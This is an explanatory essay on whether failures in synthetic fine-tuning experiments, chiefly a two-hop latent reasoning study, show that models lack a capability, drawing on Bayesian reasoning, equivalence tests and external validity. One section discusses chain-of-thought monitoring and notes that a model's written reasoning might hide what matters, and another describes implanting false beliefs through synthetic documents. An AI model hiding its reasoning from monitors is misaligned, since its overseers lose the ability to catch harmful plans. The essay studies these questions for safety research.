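# How far negative capability results from synthetic fine-tuning experiments generalize

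## What is a synthetic fine-tuning experiment, and what can its failure be taken to claim?

In a synthetic fine-tuning experiment, researchers train an existing language model a little further on facts or tasks they have invented, then test whether it can use what it has learned. Inventing the material lets them control where the model's knowledge of it comes from. Sometimes the model does no better than guessing. This is a *negative result*, meaning that the model did not perform the tested task above a stated baseline in this experiment. People often go on to make an *absence claim*, a general claim that this model, or every model like it, lacks the capability. The two are easy to confuse because "the model can't do it" can mean either.

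### Weights, prompts and written steps

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the process. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and a very large set of adjustable numbers, the *weights*, determines what each layer does. Training nudges the weights, example by example, so that the model's predictions better match the training text.

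Developers train models in stages. *Pretraining*, the first and longest stage, uses a very large and varied body of text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Fine-tuning* trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report, so hardly anyone can rerun pretraining to settle a scientific question, but a small research group can afford to fine-tune.

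A model can use facts stored in its weights or facts given in the prompt. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model answers from its weights, which store what it learned in training. If the user puts a fact in the prompt, the model has it *in context*. The weights don't change, and the fact is no longer available in the next conversation. The difference matters here because the model has to retrieve a fact stored in its weights, while a fact in the prompt is already part of its input.

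A model can also get from facts to an answer in two ways. It can write out its reasoning first, and this written reasoning is called its *chain of thought*. Or it can answer at once, in which case any reasoning it does has to happen inside the network, and researchers call this *latent reasoning*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect of writing out the reasoning with a riddle about something that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A system that answered immediately said a sugar cube, while one that first considered pencils, coffee beans and candles in writing correctly answered a coffee bean.

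### Russ, Hay and Showing

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine two facts latently. They invented a small world, the "Spouses" saga, out of 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. (The names are odd because the team wanted each to be a single token for one of the models, Llama 3.) The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" This is a *two-hop question* because answering it takes two facts. The question does not name Hay, the *bridge entity* that links them.

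For each triplet the team wrote four kinds of question and answer:

- whom Russ married
- where Hay was born
- the two-hop question with the steps written out
- the two-hop question with nothing but the city as its answer

The researchers wrote each fact and question in thirty wordings, because a model that sees a fact in only one wording tends to memorise the sentence rather than the fact. For 450 triplets, they trained the models on all four kinds of item, which made 54,000 items in total. For the other 243, they trained only on the two single facts, which made 14,580 items, and kept the two-hop questions for the test.

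The 450 complete triplets train the model to answer two-hop questions directly. The 243 incomplete ones teach it both facts without ever showing them combined. The easier questions check whether it learned the individual facts. If a model could not name Russ's spouse, its failure to name the city would not be evidence that it cannot combine facts.

All four models the team trained, including GPT-4o, could recall the individual facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were at chance level.

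### Why researchers invent the facts, and what it costs

Two-hop questions about the real world are much easier to find, but a correct answer to one may show very little. A model asked "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" could get from the song to Yoko Ono without passing through John Lennon, because plenty of text mentions both. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" often appear together in the training text, and the United States is a decent guess for a host country anyway. A *spurious success* is a correct answer that comes from memory or a shortcut, without the capability under test.

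Yang and colleagues used real facts and excluded every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. This filtering is only as reliable as the search of the training text, which is enormous and, for commercial models, usually private. Inventing the facts avoids this problem. Before the experiment, no document connected Russ with Showing, so if a model names the city more often than chance, it must have combined the two facts.

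So the method is very good at establishing that a capability is present. It is weaker when the model fails, because the step that removes the shortcuts also changes how the model learned the facts. A model encounters a *natural fact*, one about the real world that it learned in pretraining, in many contexts, spread over a long training run and mixed with everything else. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining and saw the knowledge accumulate through many tiny updates, which faded unless the fact appeared again. The model instead learns about Russ's marriage from a short burst of question templates, with no connection to a wedding, children, a profession or anything else it already knew.

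A *synthetic fact* is absent from the pretraining data by design, which probably matters a good deal. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to learn identifiers for medical terms. The model finished learning the identifiers it had partly known before fine-tuning by the tenth pass through the data, but was still learning others through the twentieth. Synthetic facts always fall into the slower group. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that models generalize substantially worse from facts learned by fine-tuning than from facts in context.

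How foreign the new facts remain depends on the training, though. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used varied documents instead of a set of question templates. For each false fact, they generated some 40,000 news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents describing a world in which it was true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Models trained on these documents generally applied the falsehood in related tasks and maintained it when challenged, except where it contradicted basic science or history. Training on thirty templates and training on 40,000 varied documents both count as "fine-tuning on synthetic facts", but a failure after one is probably weak evidence about the other. Balesni and colleagues themselves warn that an apparent limitation may be an artefact of a setup far removed from how developers train leading models. A failure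 that the setup causes even though the model has the capability is a *spurious failure*.

### Four things that "cannot" may mean

Suppose, then, that somebody reads about the Spouses saga and concludes that GPT-4o cannot combine two facts without writing out the steps. This could be any of four claims:

1. *The run claim.* This copy of GPT-4o, after this training, did not name the right cities on this test.
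2. *The recipe claim.* Models trained in this way fail. Change the names, repeat the training from a different random start, or put a comparable model through it, and the answers will still be at chance.
3. *The model claim.* GPT-4o could not do it under any reasonable training or prompting.
4. *The kind claim.* Models of this kind, say all language models built on the same general architecture, cannot do it.

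What separates them is how much a single contrary case would upset. The run claim is close to being a bare record of data, and only a mistake in the scoring or the analysis could overturn it. One successful replication would damage the recipe claim, so it helps that four models from three developers failed alike. For the model claim, a success with any other honest training set or prompt is enough. The kind claim falls if any model of the kind succeeds, including models that nobody has built yet. For a given model, each claim takes in the one before it and adds cases that nobody has run. (The recipe claim also covers other models, which the model claim does not, so the ordering is by what each rules out about the model in hand.)

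In a different setup in Balesni and colleagues' paper, where one fact was invented and the other was natural, Llama 3 8B answered about a fifth of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. This result refutes the kind claim in its general form and the model claim for Llama 3 8B, but it does not affect the run claim or the recipe claim about the Spouses saga.

The word "reasonable" in the model claim excludes training that supplies the answers and training so extensive that it builds the capability from nothing. For example, a model drilled on the sentence "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" will produce it on demand, but nobody would count that as combining two facts. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of judgement, and two people who disagree about whether a model "can" do something may be disagreeing about where that line is.

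### What it is for a model to have a capability

The model claim is what most people mean when they say that a model lacks a capability, and it assumes some idea of what a capability is. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow their definition from the philosophy of human ability. Roughly, a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) later adopted this definition.

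"Trying" is in scare quotes because the account does not require the model to have intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers when adding is the best explanation of its output. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for this. The output should change when something that matters to the task changes, such as one of the numbers, but not when "what is 23 + 34" is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to reply "57" to every question answers 23 + 34 correctly but fails the test, because it would also reply "57" to 24 + 34. In the Spouses saga, replacing Russ with another person should change the city to the birthplace of that person's spouse, while replacing "Russ's spouse" with "the person Russ married" should not change the output.

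Under the full definition, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling method, under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Denying the capability therefore means claiming that the model would not reliably succeed under any such set of conditions. The definition separates *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, its display on a given occasion, as linguists and psychologists have done since Chomsky. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model may be unable to reply in the format required by a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs, yet show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists other reasons why performance may fall short of competence, including extra task demands and interference between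 mechanisms inside the network.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning, which changes the weights, strictly produces a different model. They treat success after a small amount of fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability. A fine-tuned model's failure is likewise a fact about that model first, and any conclusion about the original needs a further argument.

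The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a well-known objection to conditional accounts of ability with an example from Keith Lehrer. A man has a pathological aversion to small round red candies. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to. He meets the condition for having the ability, yet he seems to lack it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a parallel case in which a model is trained against hate speech so effectively that no prompt could get it to attempt any. They mention a repair to the account, which requires that some action be practically available to the agent that would achieve the result if the agent tried it. According to the encyclopedia, this repair leaves "practically available" unexplained.

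This problem matters in practice for negative results, because the conditional account is much harder to apply to failures than to successes. A model might contain a working procedure for combining facts that nothing in the Spouses training triggers. The simple conditional suggests that this model is able to combine facts, but anyone predicting its behaviour in use would want to know whether anything else triggers the procedure. The behavioural test doesn't settle the matter either. A model that names cities at random will usually fail that test, so its wrong answers don't count as failed attempts and, strictly, show nothing about what would happen if it tried.

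### Why safety researchers care about latent reasoning

Much of the interest in these experiments comes from the hope that a model must write down its reasoning to plan anything complicated, since people or an automated monitor could then read it and catch a harmful plan before the model carried it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *propensity* to think out loud, which a model might lose or override, from a *necessity* to do so. The case for necessity rests on the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. Within one pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, and the written tokens are the only route by which a late result can get back to an early layer. A long enough chain of steps must therefore go through the text. How long is an empirical question, and the Russ and Hay example bears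 on it. Balesni and colleagues reason that if two steps were already beyond latent reasoning, many complex tasks would need a chain of thought too. Korbak and colleagues add that the written text might still hide what matters, and that some serious harms may not take much reasoning. The inference also needs at least the model claim, made about the model actually in use, and a run claim about an older and smaller model is a poor substitute. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of one set of two-hop questions about natural facts with no written steps.

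## How strong is a failure as evidence of absence?

If a model trained on the Spouses saga had named the held-out cities well above chance, it would have shown that it can combine two facts without writing out the steps, because Balesni and colleagues had ruled out the other ways of getting the right answer. The failure they observed is much weaker evidence, since a model with the capability might also fail their test. A claim that a capability is absent is universal, and a single counterexample falsifies a universal claim, as Trott notes in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, but no number of failures proves one. Failures can only make the capability less probable, by an amount that depends on the test's *sensitivity*, the probability that the experiment detects the capability if the model has it.

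### Bayes' rule applied to a failed test

Let *p* be the probability that somebody gives to the capability before the experiment, *s* the sensitivity, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the probability that a model without the capability passes anyway. A failure can come about in two ways. The model may have the capability and the test may miss it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*). Or the model may lack it and fail as it should, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that failed has the capability after all is

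P(capable | failed) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose somebody starts out undecided, with *p* = 0.5, and the test has no false positives, which inventing the facts is meant to ensure. If the test's sensitivity is 0.9, a failure lowers the probability of the capability to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the sensitivity is 0.2, a failure lowers it only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

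For a success, the corresponding probability is *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. With no false positives this equals 1, however insensitive the test. If shortcuts let 30% of incapable models pass, as might happen with questions about real facts, then at a sensitivity of 0.9 the capability is only 75% probable after a success and 12.5% probable after a failure. Removing the shortcuts therefore makes a success much stronger evidence, raising the 75% to certainty, but makes a failure only slightly stronger, lowering the 12.5% to 9%. If inventing the facts also lowers the sensitivity, a failure can easily be weaker evidence than it was before.

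The starting probability matters as well. Somebody who was 90% sure of the capability is still 88% sure after a failure at sensitivity 0.2, but only 47% sure after one at 0.9. People who distrust starting probabilities can use the law of likelihood, a principle from the philosophy of statistics under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly, and people with different starting probabilities can agree on it. With no false positives, a failure favours absence by 1 to (1 − *s*), which is ten to one at a sensitivity of 0.9 and five to four at 0.2.

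The ratio also implies that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false whenever models with the capability pass the test more often than models without it. The slogan is often nearly true, though. If two living species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once existed, but few organisms leave fossils and people find few of those, so failing to find an intermediate is roughly as likely if such forms existed as if they didn't.

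### Finding out what a test can detect

Doctors can estimate the sensitivity of a diagnostic test by trying it on patients known from other evidence to have the disease. Nobody has a comparable set of language models known to be able to combine newly taught facts without written steps, because whether models can do this is the question the experiment is meant to answer. The experiment's sensitivity also depends on many details, including the wording of the training items, the learning rate, the prompt and the scoring, and a bad choice in any of them could hide the capability.

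A model can also appear to fail because the answer key is at fault. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a screen for this. Before treating a problem as evidence of a ceiling on ability, the researchers checked whether reordering the model's answers, flipping their signs or changing their units reproduced the reference values. They also excluded problems where the disagreement came from an ambiguous question or from differences between published versions of the same chart. Only three problems remained, and the models still passed each of them in 8 to 12 of 48 measurements.

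Screening removes only the faults that somebody has thought of. A *positive control* is a more direct check, in which researchers run the same procedure on a task they already know the model can do, to show that the procedure can detect success. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a clear example from research on the internal workings of language models. Researchers in this field often split a model's internal activity into "features" and label each one with the concept it seems to respond to. In this study, the researchers subtracted each feature and measured whether the model got worse at predicting that concept specifically. Only 45% of 405 strongly associated features passed. The rest may not have done what their labels suggested, or the test may have missed real effects.

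To find out, the researchers built artificial directions in the model's activity that ought to influence the chosen concept, and put those through the test. In the two configurations that used the smaller model, the test detected 90% of them. In the two that used the larger one, the artificial directions often had the wrong effect, so the sensitivity there remained unknown. Where the test did work, 40% of the real features passed, and a test that misses one effect in ten can't account for most of the other 60%. (This assumes that the real effects are as easy to detect as the artificial ones, which may be too generous. A different test, which switched features on where they were normally silent, supported 65% of them.)

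Besides the easier questions, which the models passed, the Spouses experiment has two partial controls. In the first, Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other triplets, and Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions directly without any fine-tuning. This shows that having to answer immediately did not make the task impossible, but the model no longer had to retrieve anything from its weights. In the second, accuracy on direct answers also rose above zero when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, but the researchers suspect that the model may learn to connect Russ with Showing without going through Hay. Each control removes part of what makes the original task hard, so none of them gives a value for *s*.

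Accuracy counts only the city the model names, so it would miss a model that had only begun to assign more probability to the right one. For the two models that allowed it, the researchers therefore also measured the *loss*, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct answer. The loss was nearly the same for the correct cities as for cities shuffled at random between questions, so there was no sign of partial success either.

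*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) found no effect for its first hypothesis, about how language models turn written theories into programs, and ruled out two technical explanations for that result. But the paper acknowledges that the study had no positive control, so the smallest effect it could have detected was not measured.

### 243 questions but one setup

For any report that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. The first question is about sensitivity, and the second has an exact answer.

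If an event has probability *π* on each of *n* independent occasions, the probability that it never happens is (1 − *π*)^*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *π*, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. If *π* were any higher, the chance of never seeing the event in *n* occasions would be below 5%. For large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*.

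Applying this limit can change a conclusion drastically. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for RNA variants that occur in liver tumours but not in normal tissue. With the limit applied, only 8 of the 981 candidates had real support for their absence from normal tissue. Many of the variants were so rare that a modest set of normal samples would probably have contained none of them, even if they also occur in normal tissue.

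Balesni and colleagues report a direct accuracy of 0% on the 243 held-out triplets. The upper limit is therefore about 1.2%, which is a tight bound on how accurately a model trained this way answers questions of this kind.

A failure is much weaker evidence if one counts setups instead of questions, where a setup is the whole combination of model, training data, training method and prompt. After one failed setup, the upper limit on the share of setups that would succeed is 95%, which rules out very little. Five failed setups lower the limit to about 45%, and twenty to about 14%. The 243 questions don't lower it further because they all depend on the same training.

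An experiment can detect a capability only if the setup lets a capable model show it and there are enough questions to notice. If a setup raised accuracy to just 20%, the chance of getting all 243 questions wrong would be far less than one in a billion billion. The number of questions is therefore effectively enough, and adding more would not make the experiment meaningfully more sensitive. This means *s* is roughly the probability that a setup of this sort lets the capability show, and most of the uncertainty about sensitivity is about that probability.

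Even the 45% and 14% are too optimistic, because they hold only if researchers drew the setups at random from all those of interest. Researchers actually use models they can afford and small variations on recipes from earlier papers. Twenty variants of a thirty-template recipe share whatever is wrong with training on templates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every setup in the family would miss the capability even if it exists. Someone who starts out giving the capability a 50% probability must then still give it at least one third, however many variants fail. Which differences between setups matter most is a separate question (see "What must match for a failure to carry over to other models and settings?").

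Published conclusions often ignore this second sample size. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that evaluate language models and estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category, although the studies tested particular models. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclose whether the reasoning mode was on or off. In their view, a capability claim that omits how the testers tried to elicit the capability is a claim about a testing configuration. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make the related point that treating any score as evidence of a capability presupposes a theory of what being capable involves.

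### A non-significant result and a demonstrated null

Medical researchers have long mistaken a failure to find an effect for evidence that there is none. A *non-significant* result would be unsurprising if there were no effect, but it may also be unsurprising if there were one. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave the trial a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. A conventional significance test comes out positive about 5% of the time when there is no difference, so the failure gave almost no information about whether the difference existed. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with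 cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Altman and Bland's other example is drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials showed a significant benefit, but a pooled analysis found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to appreciate the drugs' value because so many of the trials looked negative. Pooling worked because most of the trials were too small to detect the benefit on their own. It would not have helped if all 24 had given the drug in a form the body could not absorb. The worry about synthetic fine-tuning is closer to that kind of shared flaw.

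The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that nobody can show an effect is exactly zero, because every finite sample varies. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual remedy, in which researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter to them and then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. This reverses the burden of proof, because they have to reject the hypothesis that an effect of at least that size exists. The standard version tests against a lower and an upper limit, but for a capability usually only the upper one matters, since the worry is that the model might be better than it looks.

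Suppose 5% is the lowest accuracy on the Spouses test that anyone would care about. Getting 0 of 243 questions right rules out an accuracy that high. Getting 0 of 20 right leaves the matter undetermined, because the upper limit on accuracy is then about 14%. An ordinary significance test would find no evidence of an effect in either case. It can also mislead in the other direction, since with enough questions an accuracy of 1% might be significantly above chance but still too small to matter.

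The smallest effect that matters is hard to choose. When neither theory nor practice suggests one, Lakens proposes the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect reliably. This is workable, but the threshold then depends on those resources. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as effectively impossible for a model, with its current weights, if 128 attempts produce no correct solution, which bounds the success rate at about 2.3%. A 2% success rate is too low to be useful to somebody who needs the right answer first time, but somebody who can make a thousand attempts and check each one would expect about twenty successes.

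An equivalence test also covers only the setups that were tested. Applied to the Spouses data, it strengthens the claim from "we saw no latent two-hop reasoning" to "latent two-hop accuracy in this setup is negligible".

### When absence is the right conclusion

People sometimes establish absence, and they are right to act on it. Burton, writing for the medical-evidence network Cochrane, says that when reviewers have a large body of evidence from many patients and find no detectable difference, they conclude, after the appropriate tests, that for practical purposes the treatment does not work and further studies of its effectiveness are unnecessary.

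Repeated failures can be strong evidence of absence, by the same arithmetic that makes one failure on a weak test poor evidence. Starting from even odds and with no false positives, two independent failures at a sensitivity of 0.9 leave the capability about 1% probable. Ten independent failures at a sensitivity of 0.2 leave it just under 10% probable, about the same as one failure at 0.9. These figures depend heavily on independence, which requires that the tests not share a blind spot. But if different kinds of tests, with good positive controls, keep failing to find the capability, it is unreasonable to keep insisting that it may be hidden somewhere.

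Research on animal intelligence shows the risk of always insisting that other explanations be ruled out before a failure counts as evidence of absence. In *Vertebrate Intelligence*, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that it had proved difficult to attribute any difference in performance between species to intellect rather than to "contextual variables" such as perception or motivation. An animal that fails a learning task may have seen the stimulus badly or not wanted the food. This is a fair concern about any particular experiment, but applying it to every failure threatens to make the hypothesis that species don't differ in intelligence unfalsifiable, since there is always another contextual variable. Macphail did say that consistent reports of certain species failing specific tasks would change the verdict. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's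 null hypothesis*, called this condition unfair because failures are hard to publish, typically because contextual variables might explain them. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, later used research with birds to challenge Macphail's position.

"The setup was artificial" can explain away a language model's failure just as "the animal wasn't motivated" can explain away an animal's. The explanation deserves weight when it comes with a testable prediction that the model will succeed once the supposed obstacle is removed. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* defends a similar approach to the study of the distant past, where researchers argue from missing evidence even though they had no strong expectation of finding any. Brewer considers such arguments warranted because they provide a scaffold for investigating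 the auxiliary hypotheses. This seems to be more a reason to pursue a hypothesis than to believe it, but it describes well how Balesni and colleagues followed up their negative result.

The model may have failed because it stored the two facts in the wrong order, with the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, so that a single pass could not use one after the other. The team tested this by training marriages into the lower layers and birthplaces into higher ones. Direct accuracy did not improve, which makes this explanation less credible. The model may also have failed because both facts were synthetic. When the team replaced one of them with a natural fact, Llama 3 8B answered some of the questions directly, which makes this explanation considerably more credible.

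## What must match for a failure to carry over to other models and settings?

Replacing one invented fact with a natural one turned Llama 3 8B's failure into a partial success. The Spouses saga differs in dozens of other ways from the text about real marriages that models are trained on. Most of these differences, such as the characters' names, presumably don't affect the result, but it is hard to predict which ones do before testing them.

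Social scientists call this the problem of *external validity*, which concerns how far a causal relationship holds when the units, treatments, measurements or settings vary (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002, quoted in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*, 2023). For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure in Germany may not do so in Mexico, where people eat, live and work differently.

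In this tradition, validity is a property of the inferences people draw from an experiment. Shadish and colleagues open their account with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was picking up subtle cues about when to start and stop. Pfungst accepted that the taps were real and rejected only the inference that the horse could do arithmetic. Similarly, everyone accepts that four models failed on the Spouses questions, but people disagree about which wider claims the failure supports.

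The four dimensions translate to language models fairly easily:

| Dimension | In a fine-tuning experiment | In the Spouses experiment | A case somebody might want to apply it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Model families, sizes and release dates | Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B | A leading model released two years later |
| Treatments | Training data, its amount, the objective and the method | Single facts and worked examples in thirty wordings | Pretraining on a large and varied body of text |
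| Outcomes | Question formats and scoring | Naming the city at once; the loss on the right city | Using both facts while doing some other task |
| Settings | Prompts and surrounding knowledge | People about whom the model knows almost nothing else | People about whom it knows a great deal |

A failure can carry over even where these don't match, as long as nothing in the new case makes success easier. If a model can't combine two facts when the question stands alone, it will presumably do no better when the question is surrounded by fifty pages of irrelevant text. Extending the Spouses result to facts learned in pretraining is much less safe, because there are good reasons to think models can use those facts more easily.

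### Threats and licences

Discussions of external validity usually consist of warnings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), on trials of people using AI tools, warns that a result from one model version and one narrow task may not transfer to another model or task. The same warning applies to nearly every experiment, so it doesn't help anyone decide which results to carry over.

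In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because citing a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to write down the "licensing assumptions" that, if true, would justify carrying a result over to a new setting.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. The causal diagram has circles for age, treatment and outcome. Arrows run from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often outside the trial, and from both age and treatment to outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim add a square for whatever makes the two cities differ, with an arrow from the square to age. They draw no arrow from the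 square to the outcome because they assume that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

Under that assumption, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*), summed over the age groups *z*

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome, and do(*x*) means that the experimenters set the treatment themselves. The star marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and by 30 in older people. If older people make up 30% of the population in Los Angeles and 60% in New York, the average effect is 16 points in Los Angeles and 22 in New York.

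The same method can go wrong if the researchers measured something else. Suppose they recorded how well people spoke the language, which is related to age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers of every age speak it better, the researchers should ignore the difference and apply the Los Angeles result unchanged. But if New Yorkers speak it better because they are older, the difference may matter a lot. Both explanations can fit the same data, so the researchers have to know what caused the difference to choose between them.

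Now let *z* be the kind of fact pair in a two-hop question: both invented, one invented and one natural, or both natural. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B had a direct accuracy of about 0% on pairs of invented facts and about 20% on mixed pairs. To predict accuracy in ordinary use, where both facts are natural, the formula needs the accuracy on natural pairs. An experiment in which every pair includes an invented fact cannot supply that number, because reweighting works only for cases that the experiment included.

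The diagram also helps us judge the complaint that a setup was "artificial". Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if squares point at every circle, the two populations may share no mechanism, and the trial can't help predict the new result. Calling a setup artificial without naming a specific difference amounts to drawing that diagram. If a critic instead objects that the model knew nothing else about Russ, that adds only one square, and somebody can test whether that difference matters.

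### More differences than experiments

Even a good list of relevant differences may be too long for the available experiments to cover. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) work through this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*. They ask what trials in six countries imply about how microcredit (small loans to households that banks rarely serve) affects household revenues in Bosnia.

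The analysis follows a taxonomy by Egami and Hartman that separates differences between the individuals in each place from differences between the places themselves. Each country has borrowers of many ages, so researchers can adjust for age as in the New York example. But everyone in a trial faces the same lending environment, and six countries allow only five independent comparisons between environments. The analysis has nine terms for how environments differ, so at least four combinations of them remain undetermined. Recruiting more borrowers makes each country's average more precise but doesn't add a sixth comparison.

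The 243 held-out triplets all share a training recipe, so comparing results across them can't show whether the failure would also occur under a different recipe. Balesni and colleagues' use of four models helps test whether the failure carries over to other models, but it leaves the question about recipes open as long as every model gets the same one.

Even with too few comparisons for an exact answer, we can sometimes put limits on it. Suppose a small model trained on thirty templates scores 0%, a large model trained on varied documents scores 12%, and we want to know how the small model would do with varied documents. If the effects of the two changes simply add up, they total 12 points, but the data don't show how much each contributes. Boyarsky and colleagues suggest adding explicit restrictions and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For instance, if neither change alone can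 shift accuracy by more than 10 points, the small model would score between 2% and 10% with varied documents.

That range assumes the effects add up, which is risky for capabilities. The large model may have succeeded because it had both advantages, and either alone might have left the score at 0%. Researchers can add a term for this interaction, which introduces another unknown. They often then assume that interactions are smaller than direct effects, which Boyarsky and colleagues discuss as one possible restriction. This assumption is badly wrong when two obstacles each block success completely, because removing only one has no effect and removing both has a large one.

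Fixing one obstacle in a failed experiment may not change the result if another remains. When Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, accuracy stayed at zero. This is good evidence that the order of storage was not the only obstacle, but much weaker evidence that it was no obstacle at all, because a second one, such as having only invented facts, could have kept accuracy at zero either way.

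### Carrying over a sign and carrying over a zero

People often need to know only the direction of an effect in a new place, not its size. A government deciding whether to adopt a job-training scheme, for example, may only need to know that it helps. Political scientists have a formal test for this called *sign-generalization*. They deliberately vary the experiment, such as by running it in several regions with several measures of success, and test whether the effect is positive in each variation. If it is positive in all of them, and the effect in the new place lies within the range that the variations cover, it is positive there too. A weaker version concludes only that the effect is positive in at least some number of the variations, say eight out of ten.

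The method assumes there is an effect whose sign can be tested. To adapt it to a claim that an effect is absent, researchers would have to run an equivalence test in each variation. The weakest of these tests then limits the whole claim, so four variations with 243 questions each can't make up for a fifth with only 20.

To show that a model lacks a capability, it isn't enough to show that it fails in most setups. A model that fails in eight setups out of ten and clearly succeeds in the other two has the capability. The standard is looser for showing that a scheme is fairly reliable, where helping in eight regions out of ten is enough.

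Showing that a capability is absent requires testing the conditions most likely to bring it out, rather than those in which an effect might vanish, as a sceptical researcher would do to check that a benefit is robust. Consistent failure in ten difficult setups doesn't show that a model would fail in an easier one. Researchers can't sample training recipes at random, because nobody has a list of all possible recipes, so they have to choose them deliberately. For an absence claim, the best choices are diverse and weighted towards recipes likely to bring out the capability.

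Slough and Tyson (2025) show in *Sign congruence external validity and replication* that repeating an experiment elsewhere is not, in general, a way to learn whether its result generalizes. Unless two studies have essentially the same design, their results may differ because of the designs, not the settings. If one team fails with GPT-4o and templates, and another succeeds with a newer model, documents and multiple-choice questions, nobody can tell which change produced the success.

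This seems to conflict with the earlier point that repeated failures count for most when the tests don't share a blind spot. The two recommendations suit different stages, though. While every setup fails, there is no difference to explain, and varied designs do the most to show that the absence is general. Once a setup succeeds, the question becomes what made the difference, and then it pays to change one thing at a time. (If several obstacles are at work, it is better to start from the success and take the advantages away one by one. Starting from the failure, each repair on its own may do nothing.)

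### How narrow training differs from the real thing

Synthetic experiments usually differ most from the models people care about in their treatments, because the training ends with one narrow kind of text instead of a mixture of data and tasks. Some safety researchers who use this method have described how the resulting models can differ from ordinary ones.

One difference is that narrow training rewards the model only for its predictions on the narrow dataset, which leaves most of its behaviour elsewhere undetermined. In the Spouses experiment, a model that memorises the cities for the 450 complete triplets fits the direct questions just as well as one that looks up the spouse and then the birthplace. The model that memorises will fail on the held-out triplets, and that failure reflects what the training encouraged as much as what the model could have learned.

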